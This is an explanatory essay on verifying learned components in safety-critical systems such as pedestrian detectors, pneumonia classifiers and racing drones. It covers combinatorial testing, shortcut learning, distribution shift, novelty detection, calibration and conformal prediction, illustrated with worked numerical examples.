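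Six conditions with five values each make 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. At 200 images per combination, the detector needs about 3.1 million images, which a large company could collect. Adding the person's age, what they are carrying, the background and the state of the lens, again with five values each, raises the totals to almost 9.8 million combinations and nearly two billion images. Engineers can exclude impossible combinations, such as bright sun at midnight, but that may not reduce the total much. In a small example in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), 34 of 36 combinations remain.

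*Combinatorial testing* gets round this by covering every pair or triple of values instead of every full combination. One image of a crouching child in fog covers several pairs at once, so a well-chosen set can be tiny. For the original six conditions:

| What the set must include | Combinations to cover | Fewest images |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 375 | 25 |
| Every triple of values | 2,500 | 125 |
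| Every full combination | 15,625 | 15,625 |

Combinatorial interaction testing comes from conventional software. Cody, Lanus and colleagues explain in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) that interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures in such software. They define *combinatorial coverage* as the share of valid pairs, triples or larger groups that appear in the data. A data set with 300 of the 375 valid pairs has 80 per cent coverage of pairs.

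The 125 images that cover every triple include only a fifth of the groups of four, so a detector that fails only for crouching people in dark clothes in rain at night may well pass. The guarantee also depends on how engineers divide up the conditions. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) makes this point about software that answers questions about pictures. If engineers treat light and weather as a single condition with 25 values, pairing it with clothing produces a triple of light, weather and clothing, and they need many more images.

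One image per combination is also too few for a learned component, which may get one foggy image right and the next wrong. If the detector misses a fifth of the people in some combination, there is an 80 per cent chance that a single test image won't show the problem. The engineers would need 14 independent images for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one miss.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, objects that combinatorial selection ignores how often each condition occurs. He imagines a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs reports an accuracy of 94 per cent, and one who picks the reverse reports 86 per cent. With the German ratio of dogs to cats, the correct accuracy is 90.7 per cent. In practice, *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*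 (2024) found that the selected images resembled the training data less and less as the required combinations grew from pairs to triples to groups of four.

Engineers therefore cannot use a combinatorial test set to estimate an overall accident rate unless they reweight the results. This matters less when they are looking for weak spots, since they want to know about the rare conditions anyway.

Researchers dispute whether gaps in coverage predict errors. Cody and colleagues cite critics who found no correlation between coverage and errors on natural images, and ran an experiment to answer them. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by its digit, whether the digit contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region on a second network's map of similar images. An image counted as covered if every pair of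 its values also occurred among upright digits.

| Rotation | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 21% | 9% |

In this experiment, uncovered images were harder to classify, but the model still misclassified half of the covered images at 45 degrees. When the researchers left out the map region, coverage no longer correlated with error, because the remaining descriptions barely change when a digit is rotated. Coverage was informative only when the list of descriptions included something sensitive to the cause of the errors. Engineers who don't suspect rotation could therefore reach full coverage without learning anything about its effect.

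Checking recorded driving against the list of scenarios can partly guard against gaps in the list. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes a measure of how much recorded driving fits at least one listed scenario. A recording that fits none points to something missing from the list. Other researchers measure coverage by counting the network units that the test images activate, but *M$^3$-Test* cites an evaluation in which increasing this coverage did not reliably help find defects.

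### The pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

A network can learn the wrong thing even from a data set that contains every combination. In *shortcut learning*, it relies on a correlation in the training data that has no causal link to the right answer. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that had learned to treat background snow as evidence of a bear.

A case from medicine is better measured. For *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of the NIH images. The researchers scored each network by the probability that it would rank a random X-ray with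 pneumonia above a random one without, so guessing would score 0.5.

The network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from a third, Indiana University. Ranking the images using only the institution each one came from scored 0.861 on the new images from the original two institutions. A network trained to identify the institution was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

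The lower score at Indiana could have had other causes, such as different patients. The researchers therefore built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each institution. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well at Indiana as at the institutions it had trained on. When one rate was ten times the other, its score rose at the original institutions but not at Indiana.

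Combinatorial coverage would not have revealed this shortcut, because both institutions had patients with and without pneumonia, so every combination of institution and diagnosis was present. The shortcut relied on the difference in pneumonia rates between the institutions. An ordinary test set had the same difference, so it would not have revealed the shortcut either.

### Do the remedies work?

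If engineers know about a correlation, they can remove it from the data, as Zech and colleagues did by equalising the rates. They can also test whether a model relies on it by changing the background, for example by pasting the bears from snowy photographs onto grass, and checking whether the answer changes. The National Academies recommend both methods, which work best when someone already suspects a particular correlation.

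Even then, rebalancing the data may not improve performance. In *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how performance changes when some combinations are much more common than others in the training data. The imbalance sometimes improved performance and sometimes harmed it, and adding more data did not necessarily remove the effect. This was a pilot with one data set and several classical algorithms, so the results may not carry over to deep networks trained on images.

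*Causal representation learning* is more ambitious. It trains a network to represent the separate causes behind an image, such as the person's shape and the lighting, so that changing one doesn't affect the others. The National Academies say the goal in safety-critical systems is to guarantee that every learned relationship has a causal basis. They also concede that these methods may need controlled interventions, which are difficult to arrange. A team can photograph the same volunteer with and without an umbrella, but it can't give a patient pneumonia and repeat the X-ray. The Academies cite two general books on causality and the web page of a 2023 workshop for the theory and recent advances, but none of these sources shows a working detector.

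The goal may also be too strict. People are more common near crossings, and a detector that makes some use of this in fog could save lives. But a detector that depends on it could miss someone crossing elsewhere.

*Feature explanations* show which parts of an image most influenced an answer, often as a heat map. Zech and colleagues used them to spot the metal token, but they were looking for such clues in a network they had trained to recognise the hospital. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would reveal a network's reliance on an artefact to someone who didn't know what to look for. They planted artefacts in training images so that they knew which networks relied on them. The explanations were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred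 background. Heat maps sometimes also pointed to an artefact that the network was not using.

Feature-importance methods rate how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. In the 2025 pilot by Lanus and colleagues, these ratings did not predict which imbalances in the data would affect performance, so engineers could not have used them to decide what to rebalance.

The last remedy is *attribution*, which traces a prediction to the training examples that most influenced it. If the detector ignores a man on a scooter, attribution might turn up fifty scooter riders that a labeller had marked "no pedestrian", and the engineers could correct the labels. Adebayo and colleagues also tested methods of this kind, which did just as poorly on unknown artefacts. The National Academies compare explanation and attribution to debuggers, tools programmers use to find faults, and admit that both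 are just as labour-intensive.

The Academies call for explanation and attribution methods that scale (Research Gap 5) and for practical ways of preventing shortcuts, "or at least detecting" them (Gap 4). On this evidence, scale is the smaller problem, because a faster heat map would still only help engineers check for faults they had already thought of. The Academies offer no measurements showing that any of the remedies does better.

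### Can anyone read intent from a data set?

The most serious objection to treating data as a specification is that the same labeled data can fit different requirements. Suppose one engineer wants the detector to report people the car could hit, and another wants it to report anything with a human shape. They would disagree about a passenger behind a bus window. If the data set has no such passenger, both could approve every label in it, and nobody could tell from the images which detector they meant to build. Adding images of bus passengers would settle that case, but it would still be unclear whether the detector should report a person pictured on a billboard. Better tools for collecting data don't solve this problem.

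The usual reply is that engineers can still specify what the whole system should do. They can require a car to stop before it touches a person without defining a person in pixels, and they can check on a test track whether it does. NASA's advice on learned components in aircraft, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), makes separate recommendations about behaviour and data. Developers should show that a component's behaviour is consistent with a "validated functional intent", and also that its data are representative, relevant, complete and accurate. They can't judge whether the data are relevant without a statement of what the data are for.

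Engineers can also write specifications for parts of the component's job. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) recommends such partial specifications wherever possible, alongside requirements for the training set. One partial specification for the detector might be that it should give the same answer for an image and its left-to-right mirror image. Another might be that a person can't move ten metres between two images taken a tenth of a second apart. Developers can check these rules on unlabelled images.

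The reply holds for intent, but it doesn't fully restore the V-model's step from system requirements to component requirements. Engineers can still derive the detector's half-second limit from "stop before touching anyone", but not which images will train it to recognise a person.

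## What happens when conditions differ from the training data?

A test score predicts how well a learned component will work only if the component receives the same kinds of input in use as in the test, in the same proportions. Researchers call a mismatch between the training data and the data a model receives in use *distribution shift*. The National Academies want developers to keep the risk tolerable for every plausible mix of known conditions, which gives engineers a clear target. They also want systems to detect unknown objects so that developers can collect data on them and retrain the model. This is harder because novelty detectors tend to miss new objects that look like familiar ones.

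### What a test score guarantees

Suppose again that the pedestrian detector gets 300 of 10,000 test images wrong, an error rate of 3 per cent. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance that this estimate is off by more than a given margin:

chance ≤ 2 × exp(−2 × number of images × margin²)

For 10,000 images and a margin of 1.4 percentage points, the chance is at most 4 per cent, so the true error rate is very probably below 4.4 per cent. But the inequality assumes that the test images are independent random draws from the same source as the images the car will meet. Without that assumption, a million more test images would only give a more precise error rate for images like those in the test, not for those the car will meet. Traditional learning theory makes the same assumption, which the National Academies expect to fail in any real application.

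Sometimes only the proportions change. In the earlier example, the detector was right on 99 per cent of daytime images and 79 per cent of night images, and one image in ten showed a night scene. In December, half of the driving may be in the dark:

0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 79% = 89%

The network is the same, but its error rate has risen from 3 to 11 per cent. Engineers can predict this rise if they know the error rates for day and night, but they can't predict the effect of a kind of object that was absent from the data, because they have no error rate for it. Dietterich's *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2021) therefore lists too little training data of some kind and a missing category as separate threats to a classifier.

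The National Academies name three causes of distribution shift: training data that miss part of the intended conditions, simulations that differ from reality, and rare cases that become common. They discuss new kinds of objects separately, under the heading "open worlds", because they can appear even when a system stays within its intended conditions, as when an electric unicycle appears on a sunny city street.

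### Other hospitals and other scanners

In medicine, both the patients and the equipment can change. The National Academies give the example of an imaging system that developers train at a university hospital and then install at one that treats mostly veterans or people from rural areas. Even if the system works equally well on every kind of patient, its alarms can become less reliable because the disease may be rarer at the new hospital. Suppose a pneumonia detector catches 90 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy people. If 34 per cent of patients have pneumonia, 82 per cent of its alarms are right, but if 1 per cent have it, only 8 per cent of its alarms are right.

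A scanner from another manufacturer produces a different image of the same patient, so knowing the new mix of patients does not help. The National Academies write that studies have shown that models trained on images from specific MRI scanners lose accuracy on other machines. They add that systems for diagnosing pneumonia or retinal disease do poorly on data from other hospitals or devices. They cite no study for these claims and don't say how large the losses are. Zech and colleagues' results with pneumonia networks support the claim about hospitals, but they are weaker evidence about scanners because different pneumonia rates in the training data explained most of the drop in performance.

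### The drone that memorised a racetrack

The National Academies describe a racing drone, controlled by reinforcement learning, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. They say human champions easily outperformed it when the track was slightly different. Their footnote cites *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023), in which a drone outraced three champions with help from a motion-capture system that measured its position almost perfectly.

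The half-second figure, however, comes from Swift, another drone from the same Zurich laboratory. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports that Swift, which used only its own sensors, won 15 of 25 races against the same three pilots. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best by Alex Vanover, a former Drone Racing League world champion. The Swiss champion was Marvin Schaepper. Neither team's results include a race on an altered track, so the committee's source for that claim is unclear.

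Swift did have trouble with other changes. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that it can fail if its surroundings look different from those in training, and the University of Zurich's *Challenge Accepted* gives the example of a room that is too bright. According to Brumfiel (2023), a reporter for the US radio network NPR, Swift also crashed if a rival bumped it.

Later work supports the claim about altered tracks. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested policies on unseen tracks after each had learned a single track, as Swift's had. Their success rate was 0.0 per cent. Adding one gate on the path a drone was already flying made it crash, and the researchers conclude that such policies effectively memorise one trajectory. They note that human pilots, including non-experts, can usually finish an unseen track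 at the first attempt. Although the race was never held, the committee is therefore probably right about the weakness.

But learned controllers aren't fragile in every respect. Song and colleagues compared their learned controller with two conventional methods on one track, first in the simple simulator used to design all three, then in a more realistic simulator, and finally on a real drone. One conventional method, trajectory tracking, computes the fastest flight in advance and steers back to it after any deviation. The other, contouring control, follows a path but adjusts its timing during flight. The table lists how often each controller completed the track.

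| Controller | Simple simulator | Realistic simulator | Real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Contouring control | 76% | 20% | 50% |
| Trajectory tracking | 44% | 0% | 0% |

The learned policy performed best under unfamiliar physics. Song and colleagues attribute this mainly to its reward, which was based on progress towards the next gate rather than on following a planned path. They could also vary the drone's thrust and drag at random during training, a technique called *domain randomisation*. The comparison is a little unfair to trajectory tracking, which had achieved 100 per cent in earlier work when engineers limited the drone's thrust, although its laps then took 6.12 seconds, compared with 5.35 for the learned policy.

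Varying the tracks during training also helps. Green and colleagues trained one policy on many tracks at once and replaced a track when the policy stopped improving on it. They generated new tracks by placing gates along smooth curves. The policy completed 69.8 per cent of unseen tracks, and a version that relied on camera images completed 60.8 per cent. Placing the training gates at random instead of along curves halved the combined score for success and speed, so the kind of variation matters as well as the amount.

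The result also depends on the test. *Environment as Policy* (2024) reported a 100 per cent success rate for an earlier method on six unseen real tracks. In tests by Green and colleagues, the same method had a success rate of 2.4 per cent, although it finished three of the four human-designed tracks. Both results can be correct because the teams used different tracks. A developer who says a system copes with unseen conditions needs to specify those conditions.

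### A limit for every mix of scenarios

The National Academies propose dividing a system's conditions of use into scenarios, such as turning right across a crossing or joining a motorway in rain, and estimating how severe the harm could be in each. The total risk is then:

risk = sum over scenarios of [frequency × probability of failure × harm]

The developer has to keep this sum below the tolerable limit for every plausible set of frequencies, not just the expected one. Suppose the braking car meets pedestrians in three scenarios and a failure is equally harmful in all of them. Risk is measured in failures per million encounters.

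| Scenario | Failures per million | Share in usual mix | Risk in usual mix | Share in winter mix | Risk in winter mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Lit street at night | 10 | 9% | 0.9 | 30% | 3.0 |
| Fog at night | 100 | 1% | 1.0 | 20% | 20.0 |
| Total | | 100% | 2.8 | 100% | 23.5 |

The risk rises more than eightfold, although the car performs no worse in any scenario. If the limit were 5 per million, the car would pass with the usual mix of scenarios but fail with the winter mix. Perfect performance in daylight would reduce the winter risk by only 0.5 per million. To meet the limit in winter, the engineers would have to cut the failure rate in fog from 100 to 7.5 per million.

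Engineers don't have to check every possible mix of scenarios. If they set a lowest and highest share for each scenario, the risk is greatest when the most dangerous one has as large a share as the bounds allow. If they set no bounds, the worst mix is fog all the time, at 100 per million, and the car must meet the limit in each scenario separately. The National Academies come close to demanding this when they call for verified accuracy throughout the operational domain. To achieve it, they suggest *cost-sensitive learning*, which weights the loss on each training example so that errors in harmful scenarios count for more.

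The proposal improves on a single average, but it assumes that the failure rate within each scenario stays the same. If the car fails ten times as often in thick fog as in thin fog, the failure rate for the fog scenario changes with the proportion of thick fog. Engineers can split the scenario in two, but then they have more scenarios to test. They also have to decide which mixes of scenarios are plausible, and the National Academies leave open whether anyone can work out such bounds by analysing the system's task. The sum also omits any scenario that nobody listed.

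In Research Gap 2, the National Academies call for benchmark data sets of this kind, with scenarios, estimates of harm and a range of mixes, for all five kinds of learned component. They say that few public data sets exist for safety-critical systems. The request seems sensible, since researchers tend to work on whatever they can measure, and ImageNet does not include estimates of harm.

### Robust learning and its price

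*Distributionally robust learning* builds the requirement into training. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss on one mix of examples. Robust training looks for the parameters whose average loss is lowest on the worst plausible mix:

minimise over parameters [maximum over plausible mixes (average loss)]

One way to do this is to alternate between giving more weight to the scenarios with the highest loss, as far as the plausible range allows, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the reweighted loss. For the braking car, images of fog would gain weight until the detector improved on them or further training stopped helping.

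According to the National Academies, a single robust solution may be extremely conservative and therefore perform poorly. A driving policy that must be safe in fog, but gets no information about whether there is fog, has to go slowly in sunshine too.

Drone-racing studies have measured how much speed is lost by training for varied conditions, although they aimed for good average results across tracks, not good results on the worst track. In *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), training with randomly displaced gates made the lap time on the original track 2.21 per cent longer. The slowdown was far greater for the method from *Environment as Policy*. On the three tracks it finished in the 2026 simulations, its laps took almost twice as long as those of policies trained on each track alone.

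The newer policy from Green and colleagues took about 18 per cent longer than the specialists, averaged over four tracks. (They report 14.52 per cent because they use their own policy's lap time as the base.) Better training can evidently reduce the slowdown a great deal. But this policy still failed on three in ten unseen tracks, and a policy designed for the worst track would probably have to fly more slowly.

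The alternative is adaptation. The National Academies expect better performance from systems that mix several models or switch between them as conditions change. Suppose the car has a separate, slower policy for fog, which cuts failures there from 100 to 10 per million, and it recognises fog 95 per cent of the time:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 14.5 failures per million in fog

In the winter mix, the total risk falls from 23.5 to 6.4 per million, and the car can still drive at normal speed in sunshine. The 6.4 figure is optimistic if the car tends to miss fog at the same moments it misses people, which is quite likely when both tasks use one camera.

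A system can also adapt by planning as it goes. In *Vision-Guided MPPI for Agile Drone Racing*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine a learned model of the gates with a controller that simulates thousands of possible flights in real time to choose its next move. They report successful flights on unseen tracks with badly displaced gates. Research Gap 3 calls for new learning algorithms and theory, and the National Academies want researchers to explore methods that combine robustness with adaptation.

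### How novelty detectors miss new things

None of this helps with an object that belongs to no scenario. To handle such objects, the National Academies want each learned component to have its own novelty detector. Han, Wang and Vaze explain that researchers study this problem under two names, *out-of-distribution detection* and *open-set recognition*. Open-set recognition concentrates on new categories, while out-of-distribution detection also covers other changes, such as a different style of image.

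Most detectors use numbers that the classifier computes anyway. Its later layers turn an image into *features*, each of which responds to some pattern, and the final layer adds them up with weights to get a score for each category. In a toy version with three features, each between 0 and 1:

pedestrian score = 2 × legs + 2 × arms + 3 × head

A person in full view scores 7. A horse might score 1 for legs, 0 for arms and 0.3 for its head, for a weighted total of 2.9. If the detector treats any total below 5 as novel, it correctly flags the horse. A real classifier scores many categories, and this method, the *maximum logit*, uses the highest score.

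Another method, the *Mahalanobis distance*, compares an image's features with the average features of each known category and flags the image if it is far from all of them. It measures distance relative to how much the features normally vary:

distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the image's list of features, μ is a category's average list, and Σ describes how the features vary together. With a single feature, the formula gives the number of standard deviations from the average, squared.

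Suppose a person rides past on an electric scooter. The rider's legs, arms and head are visible, so the pedestrian score is 7 and the detector raises no alarm. The network has no feature for the scooter because it could distinguish the training categories without one. The car may predict a walking pace for someone travelling at 25 km/h.

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that maximum-logit detectors succeed mainly because they respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. In one experiment, they trained a network on six of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Images from those six categories strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with about six for images from the other four.

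The researchers then tested whether the missing features belonged to the object. They trained another network on eight categories, then identified the features that normally signal an object's presence by blurring the object in each photograph, leaving the background sharp, and recording which features changed. When the network received 857 images from seven new categories, weaker responses in these features explained nearly all the variation in the novelty scores. For the image that looked most novel, they accounted for about 83 per cent of the drop that the researchers traced to the object.

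The hypothesis predicts errors in both directions. A pedestrian half hidden behind a van may lack enough familiar features and cause a false alarm. A new object with many familiar features will pass, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap": classifiers confuse new categories with similar known ones, and do so with high confidence. (Whether confidence is any use for single inputs is a subject of its own.)

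The National Academies give much the same explanation, and call deep networks "lazy" because they represent only what their training task requires. Researchers therefore train on data that are as varied as possible, hoping that some feature will respond to something new. This helped only a little in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. *SpHOR* (2025) instead tries to shape the features so that unknown categories are separate from known ones. Such methods can make better use of the variation in the training data, but they can't guarantee a feature for something that never varied there.

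Developers cannot fully check a novelty detector before deployment. They can withhold some known categories from training, treat them as new, and measure how many the detector catches. But this estimate is valid only if the withheld categories resemble the novelties the system will meet, and the National Academies admit that nobody can test this in advance.

Detecting when a system has left its operational domain is easier than detecting novelty, because engineers can list many of the ways it can happen. A car meant for motorways in daylight and good weather could use satellite positioning to check the road and a camera to check the light and look for fog. The camera will still make mistakes, and some of them will let the car operate when it shouldn't. An operational-domain detector also can't replace a novelty detector, since the scooter may appear on the right road in perfect weather.

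### The outer loop

Because new things will keep appearing, the National Academies require an "outer loop" around the system. If the braking car meets a new kind of vehicle, its novelty detector raises an alarm and engineers work out what the object is. They collect images of it, some for training and some for verification, and retrain the detector. They may also have to change how the car plans its path, because a scooter moves differently from a pedestrian.

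The loop depends on accurate alarms. At the setting used in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, the best detector flagged about 36 per cent of new objects and 5 per cent of familiar ones. At those rates, if one object in 10,000 on the road were new, engineers would get about 1,400 false alarms for every new object they found. The benchmark is hard, so the real ratio may be better, but someone would still have to sort through the alarms. New objects that cause no alarm enter the loop only if engineers also examine near misses and moments when a driver took over. The loop can help protect people on an unfamiliar type of vehicle only after a car has encountered the first one.

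Retraining brings its own risk, because the same parameters handle old and new cases. In *catastrophic forgetting*, a network gets worse at earlier tasks as it learns new ones. Green and colleagues avoided this by training on many tracks together instead of one after another, and a carmaker can similarly keep the old images in the training set. This may not be enough. Suppose the engineers retrain the car on more images of fog. Failures in fog fall from 100 to 50 per million, but failures in daylight rise from 1 to 2:

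usual mix: 0.9 × 2 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 50 = 3.2 per million

winter mix: 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 14 per million

The update makes the car safer in winter, when the risk was 23.5, but more dangerous in the usual mix of conditions, where it was 2.8. A test on new images of fog would show only the improvement. Engineers therefore have to repeat the tests for every scenario after each update, whether or not a regulator must certify the car again. They also need a new set of unfamiliar objects to test the novelty detector.

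## Can a learned component tell when it is likely to be wrong?

The National Academies want every learned component to quantify its uncertainty about each input. Low uncertainty should guarantee that the answer is accurate, and high uncertainty should trigger a safeguard. They suggest this as one way for engineers to get from 97 per cent accuracy to one error in a billion. Statistical methods can turn a network's rough confidence into a guarantee, and they are practical for error rates of around 1 per cent. For an error rate of 10⁻⁹, they would need about a billion labelled examples, all representative of the conditions in which people will use the system.

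### Noise and ignorance

A pedestrian detector's output may be uncertain because the image is ambiguous, such as a grey figure in fog, or because the training data included too few similar images. Researchers call uncertainty from noise or ambiguity *aleatoric* and uncertainty from lack of knowledge *epistemic*. The distinction matters because more training images reduce only epistemic uncertainty. A better camera or more careful labelling may reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but some will remain because, for example, a camera cannot capture a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

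A single probability doesn't show whether a network is uncertain because the image is ambiguous or because its training data has a gap. The National Academies recommend estimating uncertainty from such gaps, called epistemic uncertainty, with Bayesian methods or an *ensemble*, several networks trained separately for the same task. Three networks might each give a figure in fog a 50 per cent probability of being a person, but give a strange three-wheeled vehicle 95, 50 and 5 per cent. The average is 50 per cent both times, and only the disagreement over the vehicle suggests a gap in the training data. Networks trained on the same images can still all be confidently wrong about the same thing, such as a scooter rider whom a novelty detector fails to flag.

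The Academies also describe how a car could use this information. If it can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down and move closer, or turn up its headlights at night. If the object is novel and looks capable of moving, the car should leave a very large margin. These responses are sensible, and they help whenever errors are more common among images the system is uncertain about, but a guarantee requires much more.

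### When 90 per cent means 90 per cent

A component is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the images to which the detector assigns 90 per cent confidence, it should get 90 per cent right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured departures from this by sorting predictions into 15 groups by confidence and computing the *expected calibration error*:

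calibration error = sum over groups of [share of predictions × |accuracy − average confidence|]

Suppose the detector is 99 per cent confident on 8,000 images and gets 98 per cent of them right. On another 2,000 images, it is 90 per cent confident and gets 80 per cent right. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 percentage points. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the error in the worst group instead, which here is 10 points.

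One study found that deep networks were badly overconfident, partly because of how they were trained. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. During one stretch of training, a network's error on test images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while its probabilities got worse.

Engineers can correct overconfidence after training. *Platt scaling*, for yes-or-no questions, passes the network's raw score through a curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

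probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a × score + b)))

*Temperature scaling* works for any number of categories and adjusts only one number, the temperature T:

probability of category k = exp(score of k ÷ T) ÷ sum over all categories of exp(score ÷ T)

If the detector's scores are 4 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "no pedestrian", its probability for a pedestrian is 98 per cent at T = 1 and 88 per cent at T = 2. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out images. Changing T does not change the ranking of the categories, so accuracy stays the same. The results below are for an old, small network (LeNet) and two deeper ones, tested on photographs in 100 categories (CIFAR-100) or 1,000 (ImageNet).

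| Network and images | Calibration error before | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers, CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ResNet, 110 layers, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ResNet, 152 layers, ImageNet | 5.48% | 1.86% |

These networks are old, so the first column is weak evidence of how overconfident current networks are. For simple corrections, at least, the experiments support the National Academies' claim that calibration needs comparatively little data. A more flexible method, with thousands of adjustable numbers, overfitted the held-out images and raised the 110-layer network's error from 16.53 to 25.49 per cent.

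But even a well-calibrated detector may not show which of its answers are likely to be wrong. A detector that is right 97 per cent of the time and reports 97 per cent confidence for every image has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help the car decide when to be careful. With two categories, temperature scaling keeps the images in the same order from least to most confident, so it corrects the confidence values without making the detector any better at separating its mistakes from its correct answers.

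### A guarantee from 999 images

*Conformal prediction* does offer a guarantee. Instead of one label, it gives a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The most common version, *split conformal prediction*, sets aside some labelled examples for calibration, and Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the procedure and the proof. With 999 calibration images and an error allowance of 1 per cent, it goes like this:

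1. Run the trained detector on 999 labelled images that it has never seen.
2. Give each image a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the detector assigned to the correct label. A high score means a bad mistake.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (999 + 1) × (1 − 0.01) = 990, counting from the smallest. This is the threshold. (If the position isn't a whole number, round it up.)
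4. For a new image, compute the same score for every possible label and keep each label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the 990th smallest score is 0.7. The set then includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. An image that the detector rates 95 per cent likely to show a pedestrian gets the single label "pedestrian". An image rated 60 per cent likely gets both labels, and the car should treat it as uncertain.

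The proof is short. The new image's correct label also has a score, though nobody knows it yet. Assume that the 1,000 images are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived was equally likely. Then the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking (ignoring ties), and it is no higher than the 990th calibration score in 990 cases out of 1,000:

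990 ÷ 1,000 = 99%

The detector's quality affects how informative the sets are, but not how often they contain the correct label. If its probabilities were random noise, the sets would still do so 99 per cent of the time, but only by including labels almost indiscriminately.

The 99 per cent is also an average over possible calibration sets. A team that happened to draw easy images would set its threshold too low. Angelopoulos and Bates's formula for this variation gives a true error rate between about 0.5 and 1.6 per cent nine times in ten when 999 images are used for calibration.

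### What the average hides

Like overall accuracy, the guarantee is an average, so it can hide a high error rate at night. With one night image in ten, as before, the sets could omit the correct label for 0.2 per cent of daytime images and 8.2 per cent of night images:

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 8.2% = 1%

In a more extreme case, only 1 per cent of images show a person, and sets that never include "pedestrian" could still be right 99 per cent of the time.

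Angelopoulos and Bates describe a remedy for each case. Engineers can calibrate separately for day and night, or for images with and without people, and the guarantee then holds within each group. Engineers have to identify the groups and collect calibration images for each one. No method can give a useful guarantee for every individual input without further assumptions about the data.

Exchangeability fails if conditions change. In December, when half of the driving is in the dark, the error rate in the example rises to 4.2 per cent. If engineers know the new proportions, they can weight each calibration image by how much more or less common its conditions have become, so that a night image gets a weight of 5 and a daytime image about 0.56. This restores the guarantee, provided that the relation between images and labels hasn't changed, but 1,000 weighted images are equivalent to only about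 360 unweighted ones by the usual formula (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of their squares).

For gradual or unknown changes, Angelopoulos and Bates report a theorem that limits the loss of coverage according to how far each calibration example is from the new conditions. They add that nobody knows these distances exactly. In their example, which predicts temperatures from weather data, giving weight only to recent observations worked well in practice but had no formal bound. A shift that the engineers haven't modelled can therefore break the guarantee without warning. The National Academies acknowledge that calibration depends on an assumed set of conditions.

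### A billion images for one error in a billion

The procedure also sets a minimum on the amount of data. With n calibration images and an error allowance of a, the threshold is at position (n + 1) × (1 − a). If that is greater than n, no calibration score is high enough to serve as the threshold, and the set has to include every label. This keeps the guarantee but tells the car nothing. A useful set therefore requires:

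(n + 1) × (1 − a) ≤ n, which means n ≥ 1/a − 1

| Error allowance | Fewest calibration examples |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |
| One in a million | 999,999 |
| One in a billion | 999,999,999 |

With a calibration set of the minimum size, the threshold is the worst score in the set, and there is a 37 per cent chance that the true error rate exceeds the allowance. The minimum also applies to each group separately. Of 999 images, about 100 would be night scenes, which is just enough for a 1 per cent guarantee at night.

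The National Academies' proposal needs accuracy to be high when uncertainty is low, and a prediction set doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a tenth of the images get both labels, so their prediction sets can't be wrong. The errors, which make up 1 per cent of all the answers, then all fall on the other nine tenths. The error rate among the confident answers is therefore 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.1 per cent, slightly worse than the overall rate.

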